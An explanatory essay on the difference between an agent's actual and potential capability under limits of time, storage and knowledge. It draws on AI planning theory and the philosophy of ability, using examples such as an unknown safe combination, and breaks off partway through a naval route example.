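# Actual and potential capability in agents with limited time and storage

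## What is the difference between actual and potential capability?

An agent's actual capability is what it reliably brings about when it aims at it, with the program, knowledge, time and storage it has now. Its potential capability is what lies beyond that but still within range of its actions, or of a better program running on the same machine. The two differ because having the right actions available is one thing and finding them is another. A person standing at a locked safe can turn the dial to any number on it, so some series of turns that she is physically able to make would open the door. If she does not know the series, she will most likely go home with the safe still shut. (Philosophers disagree about whether she "can" open it.)

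The distinction is old in artificial intelligence. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, wanted researchers to concentrate on "epistemological adequacy" before "heuristic adequacy". Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, paraphrase this as capability in principle before capability in practice. They think he was probably right about the early years, but that the field then built its theory around ideal agents that no machine could implement, so people building actual systems often ignored the theory.

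### Agents, programs and deadlines

Russell and Subramanian use the word "agent" for any physical thing that one chooses to view in terms of what it perceives and does, such as a person or a machine that sorts mail. The world around the agent is always in some state, and the agent's actions change that state. For example, turning the dial on a safe by one notch changes the number it points to. Much of the state may be hidden from the agent, as the wheels behind the dial are hidden from the person turning it.

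A goal specifies the states that count as success, such as the door being open. An outcome is whatever results from a course of action, and it can include a time. "The door is open" and "the door is open within the hour" are different outcomes, and an agent may be able to achieve one but not the other.

The agent's program is the set of instructions that takes it from what it has perceived and remembered to its next action. The program runs on a machine, and the machine sets two limits. Processing speed is the number of computing steps it gets through in a second. Storage is the amount of information it can hold, the program included. In any one tick of the clock the machine executes only a finite number of instructions, so the tick often ends without a decision. The agent then does nothing, or repeats its last action, while the world carries on. (With people the line between program and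 machine is blurrier, but methods and habits belong roughly on one side and the brain on the other.)

With a strict deadline, acting at any time before it is equally good, and acting after it makes no difference. Many real cases are more complicated. Sometimes every minute of delay makes the outcome worse, as when a taxi is waiting with its meter running. Sometimes nobody knows when the deadline will fall. In Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter, for example, the next letter arrives at an unpredictable moment, and the machine jams if it has not yet routed or rejected the current one.

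### Three nested sets

Take one agent in one kind of situation. Three sets of outcomes matter.

- **R**, the reachable outcomes: at least one sequence of the agent's available actions would produce them, whether or not the agent can find that sequence.
- **F**, the outcomes that some feasible program would secure, meaning a program that the agent's own machine can run within its speed and storage, and that acts at the right moments.
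- **A**, the outcomes that the agent's present program secures. This is actual capability.

Each set is contained in the one above it, so A ⊆ F ⊆ R. A is inside F because the program the agent runs now is one of the programs its machine can run. F is inside R because a program affects the world only through the agent's actions, so every outcome it secures results from some sequence of actions.

The letters are this text's own notation, but other writers have drawn similar distinctions. Linli He and Thomas Ioerger (2003), in *A Quantitative Model of Capabilities in Multi-Agent Systems*, found two notions of capability in earlier work. In the first, an agent that can perform each action can perform the combination. The second also requires the agent to have a plan. They argued that both notions are incomplete, because an agent that has a plan and could do a task in principle might still not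 finish in time given everything else it is doing.

The paper's definition shows how easy it is to confuse the sets. In prose, it calls an agent capable of some tasks if the agent can *find* a schedule that completes them all before their deadlines, but the formula requires only that such a schedule *exists*. The difference hardly matters for three errands, but for three hundred interdependent ones, an excellent schedule may exist that the agent has no hope of finding.

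"Potential" can therefore mean either of the two outer sets, F or R. An outcome in F but outside A requires only a better program, while one in R but outside F requires more time, a better machine or more information, whatever program the agent runs.

### A lock with ten digits

Suppose a lock opens on a single ten-digit combination. The agent can dial any of the 10^10 possible combinations, so the open lock is in R. At five seconds each, trying them all takes 5 × 10^10 seconds, or about 1,585 years.

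In one hour, the agent gets 720 tries. If every combination is equally likely, its chance of success is about 7 in 100 million. Trying the combinations in a different order does not help, as long as a failed try rules out only that combination. "Open within the hour" is therefore in R but outside F.

Then someone tells the agent seven of the digits and where they go. That leaves 1,000 candidates, and the search ends within 84 minutes.

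| Digits known | Candidates left | Time to try them all | Chance within one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000,000,000 | about 1,585 years | about 7 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | about 58 days | about 7 in 10,000 |
| 6 | 10,000 | about 14 hours | about 7% |
| 7 | 1,000 | about 83 minutes | 72% |
| 8 | 100 | about 8 minutes | certain |

The lock, the agent's fingers and R are the same in every row. Only the amount of searching left changes, and each digit the agent learns reduces the search as much as a tenfold increase in speed or time would help. An agent that knows nothing would have to try about 20 million combinations a second to match the bottom row. Whether opening the lock is an actual or only a potential capability therefore depends on both what the agent knows and how long it has, so it makes little sense to ask whether the agent can open the lock without specifying both.

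To "secure" an outcome, a program must bring it about in every situation the agent might be in, for all it knows. Without this requirement, F would be nearly as large as R, and the distinction would be worthless. Suppose the combination is 4071936625. The agent's machine could run a program that simply dials this number and opens the lock in five seconds, but that program opens only one of the ten billion locks the agent might be facing. Russell and Subramanian do something similar when they score a program by its average result over a whole set of environments, each weighted by its probability. Learning seven digits cuts the ten billion possible locks to a thousand, which is how knowledge can enlarge F as well as A.

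The word "reliably" doesn't specify a success rate, so it doesn't settle whether the 72% in the table is high enough. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes a bounded agent by two numbers, a maximum failure rate and the maximum goal depth (roughly, how many sub-goals follow one another) up to which that rate holds. The failure rate is relative to the best possible agent, which for any particular lock would dial the right code straight away. An agent that succeeds 72% of the time therefore has a failure rate of 28%. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of failing to open the lock.

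The lock example separates R from the other two sets. A safe described in Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) shows a gap between F and A. It has ten dials with a hundred settings each, which makes 100^10 combinations, and a blind search tries about half of them on average, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is defective and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, the agent can set each dial separately, with about fifty tries per dial and five hundred in total. At five seconds a try (the lock's figure, not Simon's), the average search time drops from about eight trillion years to 42 minutes.

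Suppose two agents with equally good hearing each have two hours to open the defective safe. One has a program that listens for clicks and takes at most 84 minutes. The other has a program that ignores sound and tries whole combinations one after another. Opening the safe is an actual capability of the first agent. For the second, it is a potential capability in the narrower sense, inside F and outside A, because the agent lacks only a different program.

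### Four ways a solution can be out of reach

An existing solution is no use to an agent that does not find it in time, cannot fit it in storage, cannot carry it out before the deadline, or does not recognise it as a solution.

The lock is a plain case of not finding the solution in time, but a search need not involve moving anything. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered the job of checking one's own beliefs for consistency. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, 140 logically independent beliefs already give about 1.4 tredecillion items to check (a number with 43 digits), and an ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years. The article describes these items as pairs of beliefs, which must be a slip, since 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The figure is 2^140, the number of ways of marking all 140 beliefs true or false, and although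 each one is easy to check, there are far too many to check in time.

Limited storage can rule out a search method or the solution itself. In the example of the lock with seven known digits and a two-hour limit, an agent that can remember the last number it tried will count upwards and is certain to succeed. An agent that cannot remember it has to guess at random, so it repeats numbers and has about a 76% chance of succeeding in its 1,440 tries. A solution can itself be too big to store if it has to cover every possibility. John Pollock, who worked on rational planning, supposed that a person makes 300 decisions in a week with two options each. That gives 2^300 possible plans, about 10^90, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts above the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. Any single plan would fit on a sheet of paper, but the agent may need a strategy, a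 rule that says what to do after each possible history of observations. Written out as a table, a strategy has 2^300 rows after 300 yes-or-no observations, and no memory could hold it.

Sometimes the agent knows what to do but cannot do it fast enough. He and Ioerger give an example with two secretaries. With full attention, the professional types a file in one hour and the novice in two. The file is due in two hours, and the boss also wants someone to listen to the financial news, which is on during the first hour. The professional types at two-thirds of her capacity while she listens, and finishes both jobs in an hour and a half. The novice can do either job in time, but not both. She has nothing to discover, and a better plan would not help. If the outcome includes the deadline, "both done in two hours" is not in her R.

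Thinking can also use up the time needed for acting. Under *Computational Limits* in their textbook on artificial intelligence, David Poole and Alan Mackworth describe an agent that takes ten minutes to work out what would have been best ten minutes ago. The agent could have carried out the right action at the start, but by the time it works out what that action was, circumstances have changed.

The last of the four, a test that tells a solution from a failure, is the easiest to overlook. A search needs one as well as a way to produce candidates. The lock provides the test by opening. If its bolt instead slid back silently and returned as soon as the next number was dialed, an agent working through its 1,000 candidates would dial the right one within 84 minutes and not notice. A chess player has this problem on every move. She has perhaps thirty or forty legal moves and can look at each in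 under a minute, so she can certainly look at the best one, but she may have no way of telling which it is. More time for producing candidates would not help her. She needs a better test, and a perfect one would require working out how the game would go after each move.

### Bounded rationality

The study of choice under limits like these is called bounded rationality, a term that comes from Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he sought to replace the "global rationality" of economic man, who surveys every option and takes the best, with a kind of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity real organisms have. Someone looking for a flat, for example, cannot list every flat in the city, value each one and work out the odds of getting it. Simon proposed satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a set standard and then taking it.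 *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) suggests judging a software agent's decision by the information, time and resources it had when it made the decision, so that a decision can be correct even though a better one existed. Hardly anyone denies that agents have such limits, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people disagree about whether standards of good reasoning should be adjusted to those limits or should stay fixed, with agents counted as falling short.

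## Can someone do a thing if she can perform the steps but does not know which ones?

Maisy is standing in front of a safe whose combination is 448-961-5237. She doesn't know the combination and has little time to guess. She can dial 448-961-5237 as easily as any other number, and dialling it would open the safe. Yet if someone asks whether Maisy can open the safe, the natural answer is no.

Wolfgang Schwarz's *Ability and possibility* (2020) adds two cases to hers. Cyril can say "three", "one", "four" and so on in any order, but he does not know the first ten digits of pi. Charley can play the Moonlight Sonata but does not know that it is Eddie's favourite piece. Two well-known philosophical accounts of "can" both have difficulty explaining whether Cyril can recite the digits and whether Charley can play Eddie's favourite piece.

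### Ability as possibility

On an analysis that David Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer proposed in the 1970s, "can" expresses a kind of possibility. A possible world is a complete way that things might have been. It is accessible if it matches the actual world in whichever facts the conversation treats as fixed. Writing φ for any act:

"S can φ" is true if and only if there is at least one accessible world in which S does φ.

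"Hydrangeas can grow here" is true if hydrangeas grow in some possible world with the same soil and climate. This analysis is popular because it covers so many uses of "can". In "I can't come to the party, I have to look after my children", for example, the speaker's obligations limit which worlds count.

This account implies that Maisy can open the safe, which is wrong, or at least unexpected. Nothing about her or the safe rules out her dialling 448-961-5237, so she dials it in some accessible world, and in that world the safe opens. Treating more facts as fixed could make every world in which she opens the safe inaccessible. But she opens the safe in every world in which she dials that number at it, so this would also make it false that she can dial the number, which she plainly can.

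What the possibility analysis picks out, in Maisy's case, is a reachable outcome.

### Ability as success on trying

In 1912, G. E. Moore proposed a different, conditional analysis, on which S can φ if and only if S would φ if she tried. Maisy would almost certainly fail if she tried to open the safe, and so would Cyril if he tried to recite the digits. Moore's analysis therefore gives the natural answer that neither can.

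The view that being able to do something means that one would do it if one tried has well-known problems. It doesn't fit hydrangeas, which can grow but don't try to. A more serious problem is that some people would succeed if they tried but cannot try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), in its 2025 revision, retells an example from Keith Lehrer. Someone offers him a bowl of small red sweets, but he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would have taken one if he had chosen to, but he is unable to touch them. The view also implies that a patient in a coma can get up and leave, since she would do so if she tried.

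Luck causes a different problem. Suppose that 448-961-5237 is, by chance, the first number Maisy would dial if she tried to open the safe. She would then succeed if she tried, so on Moore's analysis she can open it, even though she knows no more than before.

Matthew Mandelkern, Ginger Schultheis and David Boylan repaired the analysis in 2017. On their version, someone is able to do a thing if there is some practically available action such that, if she tries to do *that*, she does the thing. The objection in the encyclopedia is that "practically available" is itself an ability term, which they do not explain. Their version also gives the unexpected answer about Maisy again, because dialling 448-961-5237 is such an action.

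### Effective and transparent ability

Schwarz thinks that "Maisy can open the safe" is true in one sense and false in another. He first defines the two senses for a person facing a particular choice. Her actions are caused by her volitional state, which is roughly what she intends or wants. Some other volitional states are available to her, but not all. For example, someone with a severe fear of spiders may be unable to form the intention to pick one up.

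His Analysis 1 then has two clauses:

- S can φ **effectively** if and only if some available variation of her volitional state would cause her to φ.
- S can φ **transparently** if and only if (i) some available variation of her volitional state would cause her to φ, and (ii) she knows that it would, provided that φing is under her volitional control.

An act is under someone's volitional control if some intention available to her would cause her to do it. Maisy can open the safe effectively, because she can form the intention to dial 448-961-5237, and that would lead to an open safe. She cannot open it transparently, because she doesn't know which intention would do so. Cyril and Charley are in the same position. Both senses are easy to notice in Charley's case, because playing the Moonlight Sonata is an achievement, unlike turning a dial. Sometimes the effective sense is the obvious one.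 For example, people who say that Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds do not mean that he can decide to finish in exactly that time.

The proviso in clause (ii) is there to cover the case of Dotty, who is in a room with one door. The door is unlocked, but she has good reason to believe that it is locked. She can open it simply by deciding to, even though she believes that no decision of hers would work. She does know that *if* she can open the door, deciding to open it would be enough. If the room instead has three doors, only one of them unlocked, and an alarm locks that one too as soon as she tries a wrong door, Dotty no longer knows what she would have to do, even on the assumption that she can get out, so she can leave only by luck.

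The four standards can be compared case by case:

| Case | Possibility | Moore | Effective | Transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maisy opens the safe | yes | no | yes | no |
| The same, but her first guess would happen to be right | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Someone with a severe fear of spiders picks one up | depends on the fixed facts | yes | no | no |
| Dotty opens the only door | yes | yes | yes | yes |

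To be able to open the safe, Maisy must have the combination herself, in time to act on it. "If the combination is 448-961-5237, then Maisy can open the safe" sounds just as false as "Maisy can open the safe", even if that is the combination. Schwarz also imagines a brain scanner that would signal to Maisy that she was about to open the safe as soon as it detected her intention to dial the right number. She would then open the safe knowingly, but the scanner would not help her choose the number, and intuitively she still can't open the safe.

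Transparent ability also depends on time. In the earlier example of a lock with seven known digits, an agent with two hours does not know which number is right, but it knows it has time to try all the remaining ones, so it can open the lock transparently. With only one hour, it has no plan that it knows will work.

Transparent ability is close to actual capability but not the same. Schwarz later generalises his account (Analysis 2) by replacing the knowledge in clause (ii) with a decision that warrants *believing* that one will succeed, with the same proviso. He accepts that Cyril would then count as able to recite the digits even if he were only 40% confident of the correct sequence, as long as he had much less confidence in every other one. Cyril would get it right whenever he gave his best guess. But actual capability requires a method that secures the outcome, and guessing this way is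 right in only 40% of the situations he might be in, for all he knows.

### Beating Karpov

The dispute about Maisy's safe grew out of an argument in moral philosophy. Objective consequentialism is the view that an agent ought to do whichever of her available actions will in fact have the best consequences. Critics have long complained that nobody knows which action that is. In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, Frances Howard-Snyder (1997) turned this complaint into an argument about ability. She pointed out that she cannot beat the chess champion Anatoly Karpov, although she can make each of many series of moves and at least one of those series would beat him, and that producing the best consequences over a lifetime is even harder.

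Vuko Andrić (2016), in *Is Objective Consequentialism Compatible with the Principle that “Ought” Implies “Can”?*, sets the argument out roughly as follows:

1. According to objective consequentialism, you ought to produce the best consequences in every possible situation.
2. In some situations you cannot produce the best consequences.
3. You ought to do something only if you can do it.
4. So in some situations it is not true that you ought to produce the best consequences.
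5. So objective consequentialism is false.

The argument depends mainly on step 2, which the chess game is meant to support. Suppose that the best consequences would follow only if Frances, a chess amateur, beat Karpov, and that the winning series begins with moving her king's pawn two squares. She can make that move and each of the later ones, but she does not know that making them would beat him. She therefore cannot beat him, and so cannot produce the best consequences.

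(Chess is not quite like a safe, because Karpov answers each move. A fixed series of moves wins only if he replies in the right way, so the claim that at least one series would beat him assumes some fact about how he would reply to each. Against an opponent who never made a mistake, there might be no such series.)

Howard-Snyder argues, much as Moore does, that an agent can do something only if she would very likely do it if she chose to. Success doesn't have to be guaranteed, because the tennis player Pete Sampras can ace most opponents even though he sometimes fails when he chooses to. On this view Frances can't beat Karpov, because she doesn't know which moves would win and would almost certainly lose even if she chose to beat him.

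Andrić considers another argument that Frances can't win, based on a theory of know-how that Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson have defended. On this theory, knowing how to do something means knowing, of some way of doing it, that it is a way of doing it. Frances doesn't know that the winning moves are a way to win, so she doesn't know how to win, and in everyday speech people who don't know how to do something usually can't do it. The argument depends on the theory, which philosophers who follow Gilbert Ryle reject because they deny that know-how is knowledge of facts.

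Howard-Snyder's standard of likelihood is not entirely consistent. Andrew Cortens objected that we sometimes don't know which moral theory is correct, so by her reasoning we are sometimes unable to do what we ought. She replied that moral truths are usually not hard to discover, and that earnestly trying to do right almost always makes it likelier that one will. Here she requires only that trying *significantly increase* the likelihood of success, which is a much weaker requirement than making success very likely. Someone who tries hard to produce the best consequences may well have a considerably better chance of doing so than someone who acts at random, so by the weaker standard it is less clear that step 2 is true.

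### Carlson's objections

Erik Carlson (1999) introduced the safe example in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism*, where he made two objections, the first to step 2. He argued that you can open the safe because you can dial 448-961-5237 and would open the safe by dialling it. He replaced Howard-Snyder's necessary condition with a looser one: you can do a thing only if you would do it by doing something else, which you would succeed in doing if you tried. Someone who doesn't know the combination meets this condition, so it does not rule out her being able to open the safe. In work published after his death, Lewis treated a similar condition as sufficient for ability: someone can do a thing if some basic action of hers would amount to doing it and no obstacle prevents that action. Both conditions are close to Schwarz's effective ability.

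According to Andrić, Howard-Snyder granted in *Response to Carlson and Qizilbash* (1999) that Frances could, in one sense, have beaten Karpov, but said that this isn't the sense that matters for what Frances ought to do, and that in everyday speech we would say she could not have won.

Andrić strengthens the reply with an example from Eric Wiland's *Monkeys, Typewriters, and Objective Consequentialism* (2005). You cannot write an article that explains how to cure AIDS. But if a cure exists and an article could explain it, some sequence of keystrokes would produce that article, and you can press every key in the sequence, given a keyboard and enough time. Andrić argues that if you could write the article, ordinary morality would require you to, because it would do so much good. Ordinary morality does not require this, so you can't write it. A theory of ability on which you can write the article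 therefore gives people too many abilities, and Andrić concludes that Carlson's first objection fails.

In his second objection, Carlson accepts, for the sake of argument, that Frances cannot produce the best consequences. He distinguishes two meanings of "you ought to produce the best consequences". It can mean that there is a particular action you ought to do, and it has the property of producing the best consequences, or that you ought to perform an act of the type "producing the best consequences". Objective consequentialism, he says, requires only the particular action, such as dialling 448-961-5237, and you can do that.

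Howard-Snyder answered each reading of this. If Frances's duty is to perform *an act that has the best consequences*, she still doesn't know which act that is, so the original problem remains. If her duty is just to make certain chess moves, the theory becomes an enormous list of unrelated duties: one person must move a pawn, another must check her email, and a third must take two steps to the left.

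Andrić thinks that Carlson should have accepted the list. Objective consequentialism's general formula states what *makes* an act obligatory and explains what all the items on the list have in common, but it is not itself an obligation. Similarly, "the correct answer is the true one" explains why each correct answer in a quiz is correct, but a contestant could not use it as advice. So Frances ought to make the winning moves, which she can do, and has no separate duty to produce the best consequences. Step 1 is therefore false, and the argument fails.

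One might object that people can do what they ought to do, but Frances cannot set out to do "what I ought to do" and succeed. Andrić replies that Frances has a duty to make the moves, but no duty to make them under that description.

His defence saves objective consequentialism only from this argument. He thinks the theory fails anyway, because people so rarely know which act is their duty. Mozaffar Qizilbash took a similar view earlier, in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism: A Comment* (1999). He thought that Howard-Snyder paid too little attention to the version of the theory limited to acts we can perform, but that other arguments from "ought implies can" discredit that version too.

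### Inability or only an excuse?

Nobody would blame Maisy for leaving the safe shut, even if opening it would have prevented a tragedy. This alone doesn't show that she was unable to open it, because ignorance can excuse people who were able to act differently. Andrić mentions someone who opens a door and hurts a person she had no reason to expect behind it. She could easily have left the door shut, but we don't blame her, because she didn't know anyone was there.

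The AIDS article is weak evidence for the same reason. A defender of the looser notion of ability can say that you *can* write the article but are not morally required to, because you have no idea how to find what it should say. This denies Andrić's premise that you would be obliged to write it if you could. One could also say that Maisy was obliged to open the safe but is blameless for not doing so. Schwarz rejects that position because he thinks telling people what they ought to do is partly a way of advising them. "Dial 448-961-5237" is good advice to Maisy, but "Open the safe" is useless to her, however much good opening it would do.

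Better evidence comes from cases in which blame plays no part. In a later blog post, *Santorio on being neither able nor unable*, Schwarz imagines someone who urgently needs what is in the safe and asks whether anyone is able to open it. Maisy answers that she isn't, because she doesn't know the combination. She is telling the person to look for someone else, not making an excuse, and the person would be right to do so. If she said yes because her fingers could dial the right number, she would badly mislead them. She seems to really lack the ability, even though she would gain it if someone told her the ten digits.

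The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a 2024 objection by Mandelkern to the view that "able" has a sense that requires control. But several participants in this dispute accept some version of this distinction between senses. Howard-Snyder grants a sense in which Frances could have won, and Carlson allows that there may be a sense in which you cannot produce the best consequences. They disagree mostly about which sense "ought" requires.

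### Luck

If Maisy dials at random and the safe opens, was she able to open it after all? The standard example is a golfer described by the philosopher J. L. Austin, who appears in the literature in two versions. In Andrić's version, the golfer sinks a difficult putt, and Austin's point is that in ordinary English, doing it implies that he has the ability to do it. In Schwarz's version, the golfer misses a putt and kicks himself because he knows he could have holed it. This is awkward for Moore, since the golfer tried and failed.

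Anthony Kenny denied that succeeding at something is enough for having the ability to do it. He wrote that a hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it. Howard-Snyder agrees, but if her opponents insist that she can beat Karpov at chess in the one freak game in which she does beat him, she will concede that objective consequentialism has about a one in a billion chance of being true.

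Schwarz holds that a lucky success shows only effective ability. He admits that "Maisy wasn't able to open the safe, but she did open it" sounds wrong, which seems to support Austin. But "Maisy was able to open the safe, but she didn't" also sounds odd, even though people often have abilities they don't use. So the oddness may come from how "was able to" works in the past tense, and may tell us little about ability.

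Kenny's other example is a shuffled pack of cards lying face down. You can draw a card that is red or black, since any card will do, but you can't draw a red card on request, or a black one. The possibility analysis rules this out. If you draw a red or black card in some accessible world, that card has one colour or the other, so according to the analysis you can draw a card of that colour. In symbols, with ◇ for "can", the analysis makes ◇(A ∨ B) imply ◇A ∨ ◇B, and ability does not seem to obey this rule.

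Mark Brown's solution was to connect the actual world to whole *sets* of worlds. Roughly, you can do A if A happens in every world of some set open to you. Reaching for the top card gives you a set in which the card is red in some worlds and black in the others. "Red or black" holds in all of them, but neither "red" nor "black" does. A program must meet the same condition to secure an outcome.

In *Ability as Dependence Modality*, which Schwarz dates to 2024, Paolo Santorio considers Ava, who is throwing a dart for the first time. "Ava is able to hit the target on this throw" sounds wrong because she would need luck, but "Ava is not able to hit the target on this throw" also sounds wrong because she might hit it. Santorio argues that when we affirm or deny an ability, we take for granted that success *depends on the person*. When success depends on chance, neither sentence is quite appropriate,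 much as neither "the king of France is bald" nor "the king of France is not bald" is appropriate when there is no king.

Santorio supports this with the example of Ben, a mediocre darts player whose magician friend is about to steer his dart to the target. Ben is certain to hit the target, but Santorio thinks it is untrue that Ben is able to hit it, because hitting it doesn't depend on him.

Schwarz replies that Ava's case has two readings, like Maisy's. Ava is able to reach the target if the question is how far she can throw, but not if the question is whether she can hit it at will. When Maisy says that she is not able to open the safe, what she says is true. Schwarz also thinks that a darts player who knew of the magician's plan would be able to hit the target. That seems right, since people rely on outside help all the time. For example, someone who knows that a porter will open the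 gate when she rings the bell is able to get in.

Even after Schwarz's reply, it is easier to say that Maisy isn't able to open the safe than that Ava isn't able to hit the target. The odds may explain part of this difference. A blind guess at ten digits is almost certain to fail, while beginners sometimes hit targets. If the safe had a single switch with two positions and Maisy had one try, it would be odd for her to say "I'm not able to open it." She would more likely say that she might. The agent with seven known digits, one hour and a 72% chance is also between the clear cases, and people need to know more about it than a plain yes or no.

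### The pianist without a piano

Charley is on an Arctic expedition, hundreds of miles from the nearest piano. He can still play the piano in the sense that he has practised for years and hasn't forgotten how, but he can't play now because there isn't one there. Philosophers call the lasting skill a general ability, and say that someone has a specific ability when she also has everything she needs to use that skill now.

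The distinction between general and specific abilities does not settle Maisy's case. Charley lacks an opportunity in the Arctic, whereas Maisy has the safe in front of her but lacks information. This distinction is also independent of the one between effective and transparent abilities. At a piano, Charley has the specific ability to play Eddie's favourite piece effectively but not transparently. In the Arctic, he loses even the effective specific ability but keeps the general one.

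The kind of ability that matters depends on why one is asking. An orchestra hiring for next season cares about general ability, so it doesn't matter whether Charley is near a piano now. Someone who wants music tonight needs a pianist who has a piano. General abilities also differ in the range of conditions under which they can be exercised. When people say that Cyril can recite the first ten digits of pi, they expect him to be able to do it in any weather and at any time of day. Bolt, in his prime, could run 100 metres in under ten seconds, but not when he had just woken up or was sitting on a plane.

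Schwarz points out that "can play the piano" has more than one general sense. If Charley breaks his arm, he can still play in the sense that he has the skill, but in another sense he can't play until the arm heals. If he has never had a lesson, and someone wants to know which instruments his disability would allow him to learn, "Charley can play the piano" may be true although he cannot yet play a note. He has the hands and the brain for it and lacks only practice. This is potential capability in its narrower sense, since a better program on the same machine would be enough. Everyday English uses "can" both for this and for the skill of a concert pianist.

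## What must an agent know for a solution to be within its power?

In the 1980s, the problem of Maisy's safe came up in the design of planning programs. Such a program takes a description of the world, a list of possible actions and a goal, and looks for actions that lead to the goal. Its designers usually assumed that an agent can achieve a goal if it is physically able to perform an action that would achieve it. In *A Formal Theory of Knowledge and Action* (1985), Robert Moore (not the G. E. Moore of the conditional analysis) objected that by this standard anyone with normal abilities can open a locked safe. He wanted a definition of "can" that a program could reason with. In the final report on his project, *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (1985), he says that the knowledge an action requires is knowledge of what action to take.

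### Knowing which action to take

Suppose an agent wants to telephone Smith. He knows that he has to dial Smith's number, but he doesn't know whether it is 221-1111, 221-1112 or 221-1113. His plan is correct and he is physically able to dial, but he still can't make the call.

In Moore's account, an agent knows something if it is true in every possible world compatible with what the agent knows. For a caller who doesn't know Smith's phone number, the number is 221-1111 in some of these worlds and 221-1112 in others, so "Smith's number" refers to different digits in different worlds. The expression "221-1111" refers to the same digits in all of them, and philosophers call such an expression a rigid designator. To know which action to take, an agent needs a rigid description of the action, one that it can carry out as a computer carries out a program.

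In the simplest case, agent *a* can achieve P by doing the action α if

∃x Know_a (x is α, and P would be true if *a* did x).

The agent must know, of some particular action x, both that x is the action in its plan and that x would bring about P. Maisy knows that dialling the combination would open the safe, but she does not know which ten digits make up the combination.

Ordinary actions have the same requirement, although people rarely notice it. A robot told to move someone's favourite block back to its original position is as helpless as Maisy if it doesn't know which block that is or where it used to be. Even putting one block on top of another requires knowing where both are. Moore defines this action as moving the hand to the first block, grasping it, moving the hand to the top of the second block and letting go. An agent that doesn't know the locations can't identify these movements,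 so Moore doesn't need a special rule requiring that knowledge.

Moore's definition is stricter than everyday usage. Dotty, who wrongly believes that her unlocked door is locked, doesn't know that turning the handle would open it, so by this definition she can't open it that way. An agent with a 72% chance of finding a lock's combination in time also can't open the lock, because the definition doesn't take probabilities into account.

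### Acting to find out

Someone who doesn't know the combination of a safe, but has it written on a piece of paper, can open the safe by reading the paper and then dialling. The definition above would exclude her, because at the outset she can't identify the second action. Moore therefore adds a second way of meeting the requirement. An agent can also achieve P by a longer plan if there is a first action x such that the agent knows two things:

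- doing x and then carrying out the rest of the plan amounts to carrying out the whole plan;
- after doing x, it will be able to achieve P by the rest of the plan.

The definition now refers to itself, so one applies it again at each stage. Here x is reading the paper. After reading it, the agent knows the digits and meets the simple condition for dialling them. She must know beforehand that reading the paper will tell her the digits, though she need not already know what they are. If, for all she knows, the paper is a shopping list, she isn't yet able to open the safe by this plan, even if it would be sensible to look.

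*Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus* (2000) uses a similar standard, under which an agent that follows a good plan can always tell which action comes next. The paper extends the theory to programs with loops, such as "keep chopping until the tree falls".

Gaining information often takes some reasoning too. Moore's example is an agent that dips blue litmus paper into a solution to find out whether it is acidic. The agent needs three pieces of knowledge:

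1. After the test, it knows whether the paper is red.
2. It knows that it has just performed the test.
3. It knows that the paper will be red if and only if the solution was acidic.

Without the second, the agent sees red paper but doesn't know it was used in a test, like someone who walks into the room and finds it on the table. Without the third, it sees the paper change colour but learns nothing about the solution. If it has all three, it can infer that the solution was acidic. To conclude that the solution is *still* acidic, it must also know that the test doesn't alter the acidity. In terms of possible worlds, the agent first rules out those in which it did something else, and then those in which the paper is a different colour from the one it sees.

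### The same action wherever things look the same

A strategy depends only on what the agent has observed, so it must prescribe the same action in any two states of the world that look the same to the agent. Logicians call such a strategy uniform.

*Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (Belardinelli, 2014) illustrates the effect with a game. Player A secretly picks 0 or 1, and then player B picks 0 or 1. A wins if the numbers match; otherwise, B wins.

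If B could see A's number, B would have four strategies: always pick 0, always pick 1, copy A, or do the opposite of A. Doing the opposite always wins. Since B can't see the number, only the first two strategies remain, and each loses to one of A's choices.

In *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence*, Eric Werner (2025) defines a strategy as a function from information sets to actions, where an information set contains all the states that the agent can't tell apart. This definition builds in uniformity, because the agent must take the same action in every state in the set. More information therefore leaves fewer states that might be the actual one, but makes more strategies available. Werner gives the example of a guest who wakes at night in an unfamiliar hotel room. Turning on the light doesn't move the furniture, but the guest can now walk around it.

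### Knowing that some move wins, and knowing which

After A has picked, B knows that there is a winning move. If A picked 0 it is 1, and if A picked 1 it is 0. But B doesn't know of either move that it wins. The two kinds of knowledge differ only in the order of two symbols:

- Know_B ∃y (y wins): in every state that B considers possible, some move wins.
- ∃y Know_B (y wins): some one move wins in every state that B considers possible.

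Philosophers call the first *de dicto* knowledge and the second *de re*. B has only the first, and Belardinelli points out that this does not guarantee that B is actually able to win. A knows which number B should pick, but it isn't A's turn.

Belardinelli lets strategies depend on the complete state of the game, including the number that B can't see, and leaves imperfect information to later work. On that definition, "do the opposite of A" is a single strategy that wins in both states, and B knows that it does, so the second formula is true. Belardinelli gives it as false, which is the sensible answer, but to get it he would have to allow only uniform strategies. Knowing that a rule works doesn't help an agent who can't tell what it prescribes. Maisy, for example, knows that the rule "dial whatever the combination is" would open the safe, but she doesn't know which numbers to dial.

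*Intelligence in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yuan, 2019) gives an example in which an agent gets only some of the information it needs. The example is a fictional variation on the Battle of the Atlantic, during which British and German codebreakers at various times read each other's messages. A British convoy can take any of three routes. One route has a German U-boat, and one, possibly the same one, has Russian mines. Suppose the British learn from a decoded message that the U-boat is on route 2, but don't know where the mines are.

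| Where the mines are | Convoy takes route 1 | Convoy takes route 2 | Convoy takes route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | lost | lost | safe |
| Route 2 | safe | lost | safe |
| Route 3 | safe | lost | lost |

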